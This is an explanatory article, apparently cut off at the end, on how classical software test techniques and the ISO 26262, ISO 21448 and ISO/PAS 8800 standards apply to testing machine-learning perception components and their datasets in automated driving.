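# Classical software test design applied to machine-learning perception in automated driving

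## What are the classical techniques, and what do they assume?

Software test design means choosing which inputs to run a program on and deciding beforehand which outputs count as correct. Testers can't try every input of a realistic program, so they use long-established techniques to pick a small set of tests with a good chance of exposing errors. Four are common in the car industry: analysing requirements, dividing inputs into equivalence classes, testing boundary values, and guessing errors from experience.

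Engineers developed these techniques for software that people write as explicit rules. In an automated vehicle, the perception component turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as that a pedestrian is twelve metres ahead and slightly to the left. This component is usually learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. Automotive safety standards now name the classical techniques for learned components too. How well the techniques work there depends on what they assume, and those assumptions are easiest to see in a small piece of ordinary code.

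### Test cases, oracles and black boxes

A test case consists of an input, the conditions under which the tester gives it, and a criterion for pass or fail. The test oracle is whatever applies that criterion. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and define an oracle as a partial function from what the tester did and observed to "true" or "false". The function is partial because an oracle may give no verdict on some inputs. A formal specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle, but often the oracle is a person who judges the output.

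In black-box testing, testers derive their cases from the specified behaviour without looking at the program's internals. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for the entry-level exam of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), notes that these tests remain useful if the implementation changes but the required behaviour does not. Black-box techniques therefore look attractive for neural networks, whose internals are hard to read. Equivalence classes and boundary values are both black-box techniques. ISTQB classifies error guessing separately, as an experience-based technique, because it depends so heavily on the individual tester.

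### A collision warning, tested four ways

Consider a function that warns a driver about an object ahead. It is invented, and far simpler than anything in production. It receives two whole numbers, the closing speed *v* in metres per second and the distance *d* in metres, and it has a specification of four sentences:

1. The function accepts closing speeds from 5 to 60 m/s.
2. It accepts distances from 1 to 200 m.
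3. For accepted inputs, it warns if the car would reach the object in three seconds or less at the present closing speed, that is, if *d* ≤ 3*v*; otherwise it stays silent.
4. For any other input, including a missing one, it returns "unavailable".

Requirements analysis comes first. The tester goes through the specification sentence by sentence, writes at least one test for each, and looks for gaps. The tests might check that, at 20 m/s, the function warns at 40 m and stays silent at 100 m. But none of the four sentences specifies how soon the warning must sound after a reading arrives, or what should happen if the sensor reports the same distance for five seconds while the car is closing in, so the tester has to ask whoever wrote them.

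Next come the equivalence classes, sets of inputs that the tester expects the program to handle alike, so that one or a few members can stand for all. The standard recipe is in Myers (2012), in *The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook whose first edition of 1979 already covered equivalence partitioning, boundary analysis and error guessing, as Faught (2002) noted in a review. A range of permitted values gives one valid class and two invalid ones, one on each side. If there is reason to think that the program treats members of a class differently, the tester splits the class. Here the third sentence of the specification splits the valid inputs in two, which makes six classes:

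| Class | Example (*v*, *d*) | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, three seconds or less | 20, 40 | Warning |
| Valid, more than three seconds | 20, 100 | Silence |
| Closing speed too low | 2, 40 | "Unavailable" |
| Closing speed too high | 80, 40 | "Unavailable" |
| Distance too small | 20, 0 | "Unavailable" |
| Distance too large | 20, 250 | "Unavailable" |

Each invalid test breaks only one rule. Myers insists on this because one error check can mask another. For example, the input (80, 250) would return "unavailable" even if the programmer had forgotten to check the distance.

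Boundary value analysis adds tests at the edges of the classes and just beyond them. For the permitted ranges, these are closing speeds of 4, 5, 60 and 61 m/s and distances of 0, 1, 200 and 201 m. The edge between warning and silence is harder to test because it slopes, from 15 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s to 180 m at 60 m/s. Kaner and Padmanabhan (2010), in *Unifying industrial and academic approaches to domain testing*, warn that combining the extreme values of two linked variables can miss such an edge, as it does here. Suppose the programmer typed 2*v* where the specification has 3*v*, so that the driver gets two seconds instead of three. The program would still give the right answer at all four corners of the permitted range and for all six examples in the table. The tester would catch the error only by testing along the slope, for instance at 20 m/s with distances of 60 and 61 m. Adding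 a test at 59 m catches a different error. If the programmer wrote "equals" in place of "less than or equal to", the program would behave correctly at 60 and 61 m but fail at 59 m.

The fourth technique is error guessing. The tester lists ways in which similar software has gone wrong and writes a test for each. Myers recommends looking at zeros, empty inputs, and anything that may have been left out of the specification because it seemed too obvious. For the collision warning, the list might contain a missing sensor reading, a frozen one, a speed in the wrong unit (15 m/s sent as 54 km/h would set off the warning at 162 m instead of 45 m), and a negative distance. The negative distance belongs to the class "distance too small", which the table already covers with a zero, but it is worth a separate test if the program stores distances in a single unsigned byte, where −100 wraps round to 156.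 The function would accept that as a normal distance and, at 20 m/s, give no warning.

Altogether this makes two dozen tests, and they stand in for 11,200 valid pairs of inputs and an unlimited number of invalid ones.

### What the example took for granted

The specification was complete or nearly so. It gave one output for every pair of numbers, and the tester could ask someone about any gaps. Real projects often lack such a specification, even for conventional code. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a focus group in which twelve practitioners at the chip maker Micron Technology reported that older automotive firmware often lacks precise expected outputs. The paper's method recovers the classes from the compiled program by working out which input conditions lead to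 which outputs. This is possible because the code contains the rules, even if nobody wrote them down elsewhere.

The inputs also had an order. Sixty metres lies between 59 and 61, so "just beyond the edge" has a plain meaning. ISTQB therefore restricts boundary value analysis to ordered partitions, and *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) likewise requires an ordering, or ideally a measure of distance between inputs. Even with an order, finding the edges takes judgement. In *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022) found no clear and objective method in the literature for identifying either partitions or boundaries. They quote Myers, who wrote in 1979, "It is difficult to present a cookbook for boundary value analysis". Still, they cite one comparison, on a real software project, in which boundary value analysis found faults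 more effectively than equivalence partitioning or random testing.

The third assumption is that all values in a class behave alike. In ISTQB's strong version, if one value from a class exposes a defect, any other value should expose it too, so one test per class is enough. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), quoted by Kaner and Padmanabhan, defined the ideal precisely as a "revealing" partition, in which the program is right for every member of a class or wrong for every member. The assumption can easily fail, as in the negative-distance example, where 0 and −100 belong to the same class but only one of them triggers the storage error. Kaner and Padmanabhan therefore call two tests equivalent only relative to a particular potential error, and accept that two testers with different experience will define different classes.

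Fourth, there was a definite right answer. At 20 m/s and 60 m, the function must warn. Kaner and Padmanabhan found "stunningly little guidance" in the literature on how to tell a pass from a fail, because most authors treat this as obvious.

Finally, the classical techniques assume that a failed test points to a fault that a programmer can find and repair. Testers rarely state this assumption, but it is why a single failure is informative. Silence at 59 m means that some line of code is wrong and will stay wrong until somebody changes it.

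### A learned perception component

A camera-based detector receives an image as a grid of numbers, about 6.2 million for a full-HD colour frame. A detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, receives a cloud of points in space. Both detectors output a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car", a position and size, and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1.

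A neural network with millions of adjustable parameters turns the input into the output. Developers set the parameters using recorded sensor data in which people, often with the help of software, have marked the objects. They divide the recordings into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm adjusts the parameters on the training set until the network's boxes come close to the marked ones. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end to estimate performance on data that influenced neither the parameters nor their own choices. Consecutive frames of a drive are almost identical, so a careful split keeps each drive within one set. Otherwise, the test set contains near-copies of the training images and the estimate comes out too high.

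Four measures recur in reports on such detectors:

- **Recall** is the share of the objects actually present that the detector found. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector finds 80, recall is 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of the detector's boxes that correspond to a real object. If it drew 90 boxes to find those 80 pedestrians, precision is 89%.
- **Intersection over union** measures how well a predicted box fits the marked one: the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores 0.5, a common threshold for counting an object as found.
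- **Mean average precision** condenses the trade-off between precision and recall into one number. Lowering the confidence score at which a box counts usually raises recall and costs precision; average precision is the area under the resulting curve for one object class, and the mean runs over all classes.

Intersection over union scores a single bounding box. Recall, precision and mean average precision measure performance over a whole dataset, whereas each test of the collision warning had its own verdict.

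### Where the assumptions come under strain

No document states which arrangements of 6.2 million numbers show a pedestrian. If anyone could write one, there would be little need to train a network. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) says that requirements usually start as vague goals and the training data implicitly supplies the rest. For example, a tester cannot tell from the requirement *Find all pedestrians* whether it includes a person behind a bus shelter with one arm showing, or a cyclist pushing a bicycle. De Luca and colleagues' approach to undocumented firmware does not help much, because the network contains no readable rules to recover.

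The assumption that inputs are ordered holds only partly for images. A tester can rank images by brightness, or pedestrians by distance, but no natural sequence of images runs from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" with a boundary at a known place. The usual reason for testing at boundaries is also weaker. ISTQB justifies boundary tests by the mistakes developers tend to make there, such as setting a limit one step too high. A network's limits come from training rather than from a developer, and they may lie where nobody thought to look.

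The assumption that inputs in the same equivalence class behave alike is hard to apply to perception networks, whichever definition of equivalence a tester picks. Some researchers call two inputs equivalent if the program takes the same path for both. A typical detection network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every frame, so this definition puts almost all images in a single class. De Luca and colleagues call inputs equivalent if the observable outputs are identical. Box coordinates and confidence scores vary continuously, so nearly every image would then form its own class. The remaining option is to group images by description, for example "pedestrian at night in rain", but a network may respond quite differently to two images that a person would describe in the same words. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) describes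 an extreme case from earlier research, in which a network classified a panda as a gibbon after researchers had altered the image's pixels by amounts too small to see.

In machine-learning perception, testers rely on a judgement instead of a definite right answer. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes that the expected output is unknown for most inputs of a learned component. Where people have marked the objects, machine-learning engineers call the result "ground truth". Barr and colleagues use the same term for an ideal oracle that is always right, which they say can be known only in the most trivial cases. Human annotators fall short of that ideal because they overlook distant people and disagree about where a half-hidden body ends.

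Pass criteria also change. The example criteria in ISTQB's AI syllabus include 95% accuracy for an image recognition system, so a system can pass while getting one image in twenty wrong. Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of test images. Wiesbrock, who works for a testing firm, illustrates this with a hypothetical classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if those proportions are reversed. At Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, it is 90.7%. Classical standards would accept either tester's choice of images, because they require each class to be represented, regardless of how often its members occur in practice.

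On repair, Wiesbrock argues that a single misclassification does not show that a network is defective, since some errors are always expected, and that nobody can locate the place in the code that caused it. The first point concerns average quality, and a missed pedestrian in clear daylight may still deserve a thorough investigation. The second is harder to answer. When the collision warning fails to sound at 59 m, a programmer corrects one comparison and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. When a detector misses a pedestrian, its developers can add similar images to the training set and retrain it, but this changes parameters throughout the network. The new version may miss objects that the old one found, and the old test results no longer apply to it.

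## What do the safety standards require, and what exactly is tested?

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to testing a learned perception component. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to artificial intelligence and applies the four classical techniques to learned components.

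### ISO 26262: four methods, graded by risk

ISO 26262 was first published in 2011, and its second edition followed in 2018. Part 6 divides software development into steps, from specifying safety requirements to testing the finished embedded software. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), the idea behind Part 6 is that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures becomes acceptable.

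The required rigour depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). For each hazard, developers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle meets situations where the hazard matters, and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. These ratings yield a level from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) includes an example assessment of camera perception that puts late detection in the worst class for controllability, because no driver could take over in time. Every software requirement that stems from a hazard inherits the hazard's level.

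The standard then grades how strongly it recommends each method for each level. Synopsys, a vendor of testing tools, reproduced the grades for tests of the finished embedded software in a 2023 white paper, *Meeting ISO 26262 Guidelines With the Synopsys Software Integrity Portfolio*. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended" and one means "recommended".

| Method for deriving test cases | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
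|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Equivalence classes | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Boundary values | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Error guessing | + | + | ++ | ++ |

At this stage the standard also lists analysis of functional dependencies and operational use cases. For software unit tests it lists only the four methods. "Highly recommended" is the strongest grade, and some engineers treat it as an obligation. De Luca and colleagues, for example, write that the standard mandates equivalence classes for components with a high ASIL.

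Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of the 2011 edition remains usable when a component lacks a specification or when people cannot read its implementation. For an integrity level *a*, their score is

*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*).

The sums run over all methods *m* of a given type. *R* is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if it recommends it. *C* is 1 if the method still works under the given condition and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the four levels, 52% of the testing methods still work with a readable implementation but no specification, and 97% still work with a specification but an unreadable implementation. For verification by inspection, analysis or proof, the figures are 50% and 26%. The missing specification of a perception network is therefore a much bigger obstacle to testing than its unreadable parameters.

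The standard tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failures because nobody can eliminate them, but programmers can eliminate every software error on an input they know about. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that each failure on the test set is serious at every integrity level and needs careful assessment. This is also a difficulty for trained networks, which usually fail on some of their test inputs. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) reports that participants in workshops with the automotive industry wondered how ISO 26262 classifies a deep neural network, and whether the standard's target values for hardware failures might apply.

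### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

Suppose an automated car fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk. If a memory fault garbled the camera image, the cause is a malfunction and falls under ISO 26262. But the camera, the computer and the program may all have worked as designed while the network still failed to detect a person in dark clothes against a dark hedge. ISO 26262 is of little help in that case because it does not cover the nominal performance of electronic systems, according to the scope in the British Standards Institution's catalogue entry *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the software level*.

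ISO 21448:2022 covers this second possibility under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The network's weakness with dark clothes is a functional insufficiency, a limitation of the intended function that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. Dusk together with dark clothing is a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver sleeping in a car that needs supervision.

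This gives a tester good reasons to choose certain conditions, but little help in writing test cases for a component. Salay and Czarnecki, working from the draft, found that it dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in whole-vehicle tests, but had no counterpart to the software requirements of ISO 26262 Part 6. Pavlitska and colleagues add that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

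### ISO/PAS 8800: the four methods for AI components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills part of this gap. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448, which covers functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. An engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance therefore falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

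Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers data, and Clause 12 covers verification and validation. Verification means checking a system against its specified requirements, and validation means checking that it serves its intended use in the vehicle. The BSI guide *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out the requirements of Clause 12. Hawkins researches safety cases at the University of York and sits on the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO committee responsible for the document.

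By this account, developers must test the AI components that can run on their own, and then the integrated AI system. They must derive the component test cases by best practice, which includes "an appropriate combination" of the four methods in the unit-testing clause of ISO 26262-6:2018. Each test case needs pass/fail criteria, and together the cases must adequately verify the component's safety requirements within the specified input space. Verification must also give confidence that the system has no unintended functions.

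What the standard requires depends largely on how "appropriate" and "adequately" are interpreted. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and develops too quickly, for detailed requirements on process or product. The document therefore focuses on principles that each project uses to build its own assurance argument. A developer who relies mainly on two of the four methods could presumably conform, given a convincing reason.

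The requirement for pass/fail criteria is stricter and is awkward to apply to learned components. In Hawkins's example, a detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames. With 10,000 test frames, a developer could treat the whole set as one test case with a single verdict, or treat each frame as its own test case and accept up to 500 failures. Salay and Czarnecki would still have somebody examine all 500 failures.

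### Related documents and their status

In November 2025 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a specification for testing all kinds of AI. It requires testers to use the test processes and documentation of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series of standards for testing ordinary software. That series also includes equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis, but testers choose their techniques according to the risks they have identified. ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific about techniques, according to Hawkins.

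An earlier report, ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), named the test oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI. Its chapter on black-box testing covers combinations of input values, comparisons between versions of a system, and metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. The chapter has no section on equivalence classes or boundary values. This suggests that ISO/PAS 8800 includes the four methods more because of ISO 26262 than because of any finding that they suit neural networks.

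ISO/TS 5083 specifically covers automated driving and has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out, and ISO published it in 2025. ISO/PAS 8800 is a first edition and a "publicly available specification", a provisional type of document that ISO must convert to another type or withdraw within six years.

### The network, the dataset and the code around them

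"Testing the perception component" can mean testing the ordinary code, the learned part, or the dataset that shaped the learned part. Hawkins describes a camera system for traffic signs in which ordinary code first prepares each image by evening out the light, removing noise and resizing it. This code may also reject an image that is too dark or comes from a damaged sensor. The learned part, a neural network, then draws boxes and assigns labels. Ordinary code then updates a database of objects around the vehicle, merging or discarding entries because space is limited. The dataset shaped the network's behaviour, but the running vehicle never uses it.

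| Object of test | Example of a test | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Code before and after the network | Does the program reject an image just below the minimum brightness? | A line of code |
| Dataset | Does every image have labels? | Missing or wrong data, or a fault in the labelling process |
| Network | Does it find a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk? | A weakness with no single location |

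The classical techniques work on the surrounding code as they did on the collision warning. If the minimum brightness is 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, a tester tries 39 and 40. If the database can hold 200 objects, the tester tries 199, 200 and 201 and checks that the program never discards the pedestrian straight ahead.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 contains a similar division, adding data quality testing and model testing to the usual levels of testing. These typically come after the unit tests of ordinary code and before integration. A system with several models needs both kinds of testing for each model, and developers should repeat the model tests periodically once the system is in use.

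Each part can pass its own tests while the combined system fails. Suppose the preparation code correctly halves the size of every image, and a distant pedestrian shrinks from 24 pixels tall to 12. If the dataset meets all its requirements but contains nobody shorter than 20 pixels, the network may do well on every test image and still miss this pedestrian. Only a test of the integrated system would reveal the problem, which is a good reason for Clause 12 to require tests at both stages.

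The division also matters for how developers read Clause 12. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm, assigns requirements analysis to helping select performance indicators, error guessing to finding unusual cases, and equivalence classes and boundary values to building test sets for "pre- and post-processing algorithms". On this reading, a developer could use all four methods without dividing images into classes or looking for a boundary in the network's behaviour.

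### Qualcomm's tests of a dataset

In their worked examples, however, Abbaspour and colleagues apply the techniques to datasets. They start with requirements analysis, using the requirement that a test dataset contain at least 2,200 real-world frames. Reviewers check that this requirement is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable, and that it covers only one thing. They also trace it back to a requirement on the AI system.

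The example for equivalence classes concerns semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The training and validation datasets must contain at least 10,000 images, all of them fully annotated. Abbaspour and colleagues derive seven test cases:

| Test case | Images | Annotated images | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02.1 | 11,000 | 11,000 | Pass |
| 02.2 | 12,500 | 12,500 | Pass |
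| 02.3 | 15,000 | 15,000 | Pass |
| 02.4 | 9,000 | 9,000 | Fail |
| 02.5 | 7,500 | 7,500 | Fail |
| 02.6 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Fail |
| 02.7 | 11,000 | 9,500 | Fail |

A real dataset has one size, so at most one of these rows can describe it. The seven rows together form a test suite for the dataset-checking program, which is ordinary code.

These seven tests are not a very good suite for that program. If all members of a class behave alike, testing three large, complete datasets reveals no more than testing one. No test uses 9,999 or 10,000 images, so a program with the minimum mistyped as 9,500 would pass all seven. The last test, 02.7, has a subtler flaw. A program that ignored the total and only checked for at least 10,000 annotated images would correctly reject this dataset, but only because its 9,500 annotated images fall below 10,000. It would also pass the other six tests. A dataset of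 11,000 images with 10,500 annotated would expose the mistake.

The requirement would also benefit from the analysis that Abbaspour and colleagues recommend. It makes two demands, one on dataset size and one on annotation, although reviewers in their case study confirm that it is "atomic". It also doesn't specify whether the two datasets need 10,000 images each or in total.

Abbaspour and colleagues apply boundary value analysis to occlusion, the share of a pedestrian's body that something else hides. The dataset must include annotated pedestrians with at most 70% occlusion. Samples at 69.8, 69.9 and 70.0% pass, and samples at 70.1 and 70.2% fail. A sixth sample is also recorded at 70.0% but fails because its annotation is wrong.

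These tests assume that occlusion can be measured to a tenth of a percentage point. In a real photograph, an annotator sees only the visible part and has to guess the rest. If 600 pixels are visible and the annotator estimates the whole body at 2,000, the occlusion is 70.0%. An estimate of 2,100 gives 71.4%, and 1,900 gives 68.4%. A 5% disagreement about the body's full size therefore moves the result about fifteen times as far as the step between neighbouring test cases. The sixth sample is harder still, because a program that reads only the recorded number cannot distinguish it from the correct 70.0%, so somebody would have to measure the occlusion again independently. The precision is more reasonable in simulated images, because the simulator contains the whole body and can count the hidden pixels.

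Even an exact measurement would provide no information about the network. The dataset check would give the same result whether the network's recall started to fall at 30% occlusion or held up until 80%. A 70% ceiling may also do harm if developers apply it to the test data, because it removes people who are three-quarters hidden between parked cars, whom an automated vehicle particularly needs to detect.

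The example for error guessing does concern the network. Abbaspour and colleagues pick a well-known mistake of camera systems, taking shadows for obstacles, and propose to collect real examples and generate synthetic ones. Their case study then turns to a different failure, missing pedestrians hidden by high-contrast lighting. The first mistake may make the car brake for nothing, while the second may mean it fails to brake for a person. They write that adding such scenes to the test set provides objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. But the scenes become evidence only after someone runs the network on them and compares the results with a criterion, and the paper reports no such results.

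### Why test the data at all?

Most of these tests, then, examine the data pipeline and provide little evidence of how the network behaves. They are still well justified, because faults in the data become faults in the network. If annotators miss 1,500 images and the training program treats everything without a label as background, the network is trained to ignore any pedestrians in those images. In a test set, a missing label makes a correct detection count as a false alarm. Classical testers could review two dozen test cases by hand, but thousands of labelled frames are too many for that, so the test material needs its own tests.

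Overlap between training and test data shows how much such faults can matter. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the same places recur in the training, validation and test sets. The measured performance of mapping networks dropped significantly when researchers separated the sets geographically. Developers could catch this fault with a classical test. If every test location must lie at least 100 metres from the nearest training location, a tester can check the rule at 99 and 100 metres.

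The techniques transfer easily because a dataset requirement of this kind satisfies the assumptions that a network breaks. The rule is explicit, the quantities have an order, each check has a definite right answer, and developers can fix a fault by labelling the missing images or moving a recording to another set. The checks are also quick enough to run on every new version of the data. Salay and Czarnecki already proposed in 2018 that developers write requirements for their datasets and verify the data against them.

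Counting works less well for other dataset qualities. Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence of nine properties of a safe dataset, taken from ISO/PAS 8800, in the published descriptions of three widely used driving datasets (KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset). They found explicit evidence of integrity, correctness, traceability and verifiability in all three. They found only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness, because the publications lacked details such as measured labelling errors or targets for which conditions to cover.

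A minimum of 10,000 images does not ensure a representative dataset either, because all 10,000 could come from one sunny afternoon. A requirement for at least 500 pedestrians at night in rain would be more useful and just as easy to check. It would ensure that the developer has test images for those conditions, but the developer would still have to run the network on them and decide how many missed pedestrians are too many.

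## Can requirements be analysed when a pedestrian cannot be fully specified?

A tester cannot derive test cases from the requirement *Detect all pedestrians within ten metres* without knowing what counts as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki attribute this difficulty to the human categories that perception components have to use because cars move among people. Research on how people categorise things suggests that rules capture such categories only in part, so examples have to supply the rest.

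Developers have a training set of examples, but it cannot replace a specification. A specification covers every input of a certain kind, including inputs nobody has seen, whereas a training set is finite and may leave out the rare situations that matter most for safety. Good performance on the training set also proves little, because the network learned from those examples.

### What survives without a specification

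For the testing methods in ISO 26262, Salay and Czarnecki calculated a score of 52% without a specification and 97% without a readable implementation. The four techniques for deriving test cases show how the weights affect the score. Suppose that only error guessing could still be used without a specification, because it draws on experience. For unit tests at ASIL D, the 2011 edition highly recommends the other three techniques (a weight of 2 each) but only recommends error guessing (a weight of 1), so the score is 1/7, or 14%. At ASIL A, only requirements analysis has a weight of 2 and the other three techniques have 1 each, so the score is 1/5, or 20%.

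A pedestrian detector lacks both, and neither figure covers that case. If lacking both rules out only the methods that lacking either one would rule out, between 49% and 52% of the testing methods remain. At most 26% of the methods for verification by inspection, analysis or proof remain.

The score counts recommended methods and does not measure how many faults they would find. Checking a network's interfaces and measuring its memory use work as well as they do for ordinary code, but neither shows whether the network detects pedestrians. The techniques that could show this may not apply when a pedestrian cannot be fully specified, because Salay and Czarnecki describe all four ways of deriving test cases as based on a specification of behaviour. They add that a partial specification makes all four applicable again.

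### Partial specifications

A partial specification is a constraint that every correct output must satisfy, without fixing the one correct output for each input. Salay and Czarnecki write it as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the input and output together. A function *F* meets the specification if, for every input *I*,

*I* ⊨ *pre* ⇒ (*I*, *F*(*I*)) ⊨ *post*,

where ⊨ stands for "satisfies" and ⇒ for "implies". A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input, as the rule *d* ≤ 3*v* did for the collision warning. A partial one permits at least one and may permit several.

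For a component that answers yes or no, such as "is this a pedestrian?", the constraints can take two forms. Anything that meets a sufficient condition belongs to the class. The example in the 2018 report is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture. Anything that fails a necessary condition does not belong to the class, and here the example is a height of less than 8 feet (2.4 metres). Applied to five objects on a street, the two conditions give these results:

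| Object | Meets the sufficient condition | Meets the necessary condition | Answer the specification requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult waiting at a crossing | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian |
| Lamp post, 5 metres tall | No | No | Not a pedestrian |
| Person in a wheelchair | No | Yes | Either |
| Litter bin | No | Yes | Either |
| Shop-window mannequin | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian |

The first two rows give a tester test cases with definite verdicts for any number of adults and lamp posts. The last row is wrong. Salay and Czarnecki say only that their conditions hold "with high likelihood", and they suggest further constraints from context, for example that a pedestrian cannot be inside a shop window. Other constraints might describe how the output should respond to a known change in the input, or how pedestrians' heights are distributed. A tester can use a height distribution to check whether a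 whole dataset looks odd, but not to prove that any single output is wrong.

The third row is the most serious for safety. A detector that ignored everyone in a wheelchair would satisfy both conditions. A tester can catch this only with examples of people in wheelchairs, so Salay and Czarnecki add data requirements to the strongest partial specification developers can find.

They want developers to program any safety requirement that can be specified completely, instead of training a network to meet it. Sometimes a stricter requirement makes this possible. For example, *detect all obstacles within ten metres* covers all pedestrians, and ordinary code can meet it with lidar or radar. "Obstacle" needs a minimum size so that the car doesn't brake for a leaf, but engineers can state that size in centimetres. The stricter requirement is enough for avoiding a collision, but not if the car can't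 avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which one is a person.

### The grounding problem

The sufficient condition is easy to write in formal logic: there are two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and they are connected. But to check the formula against an image, a program needs definitions of "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The formula defines one concept that nobody can fully specify using four others with the same problem. Replacing "leg" with "thigh, knee, shin and foot" makes the list longer but still doesn't define the parts in terms of pixels, and a long coat hides most of them.

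Salay and Czarnecki propose choosing a specification language closer to the image. A jointed wire-frame figure captures what people mean by a standing body, and a program can lay it over the pixels to check whether it fits. Researchers have used a similar idea, the deformable part model, to detect pedestrians, though developers still train such a model partly from examples. Salay and Czarnecki accept this as long as the specification covers a large set of cases, has a formal meaning, has limits that people can understand and supports automated reasoning. But the tester then has a second learned component to check. If its training examples included nobody in a wheelchair, it may share the detector's blind spot.

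Requirements can also be checked in simulation. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) expresses requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. One example requires the perception system to correctly classify another road user within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar. In a simulated street, software can check this without a specification of what a pedestrian looks like, because the simulator placed every object and has a record of what each one is. However, the requirement then covers only simulated pedestrians, and the people who built the 3D models decided what those look like.

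### Breaking a vehicle requirement down

Even if everyone agreed on what a pedestrian is, deriving requirements for a network's output from a vehicle's safety goals would still take a lot of work. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies about this in seven sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. Breaking down requirements came up in every session, and 90% of the participants discussed it.

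Participants disagreed about whether the traditional method works. One described starting from a top-level goal, such as at most one collision in a billion hours, and dividing it among the parts of the system. Another thought it impossible to capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle in requirements, and expected to begin with a rough set and learn the rest through testing. The last steps, from requirements on the function to requirements on the data and its annotation, seemed especially hard. One engineer could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes, because that depended on how other people's software worked. Another asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision were only 50%.

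Habibullah and colleagues recruited through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts, so the percentages describe only these participants. Still, the second approach reverses the classical order, in which tests follow from requirements. If engineers adjust a requirement after each failed test, they may describe what the network does instead of what the vehicle needs.

### A stop-sign detector, from vehicle to component

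Hawkins follows the traditional route all the way down for a detector of stop signs. Safety analysis of the vehicle first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The number of signs that a car is likely to meet in that distance then gives a permissible probability of missing any one of them. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the system architect works out how many of those frames need a detection for the car to respond safely. Finally, the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions determine how far away the detector has to find the sign. The result is three safety requirements:

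1. The detector finds stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
3. It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

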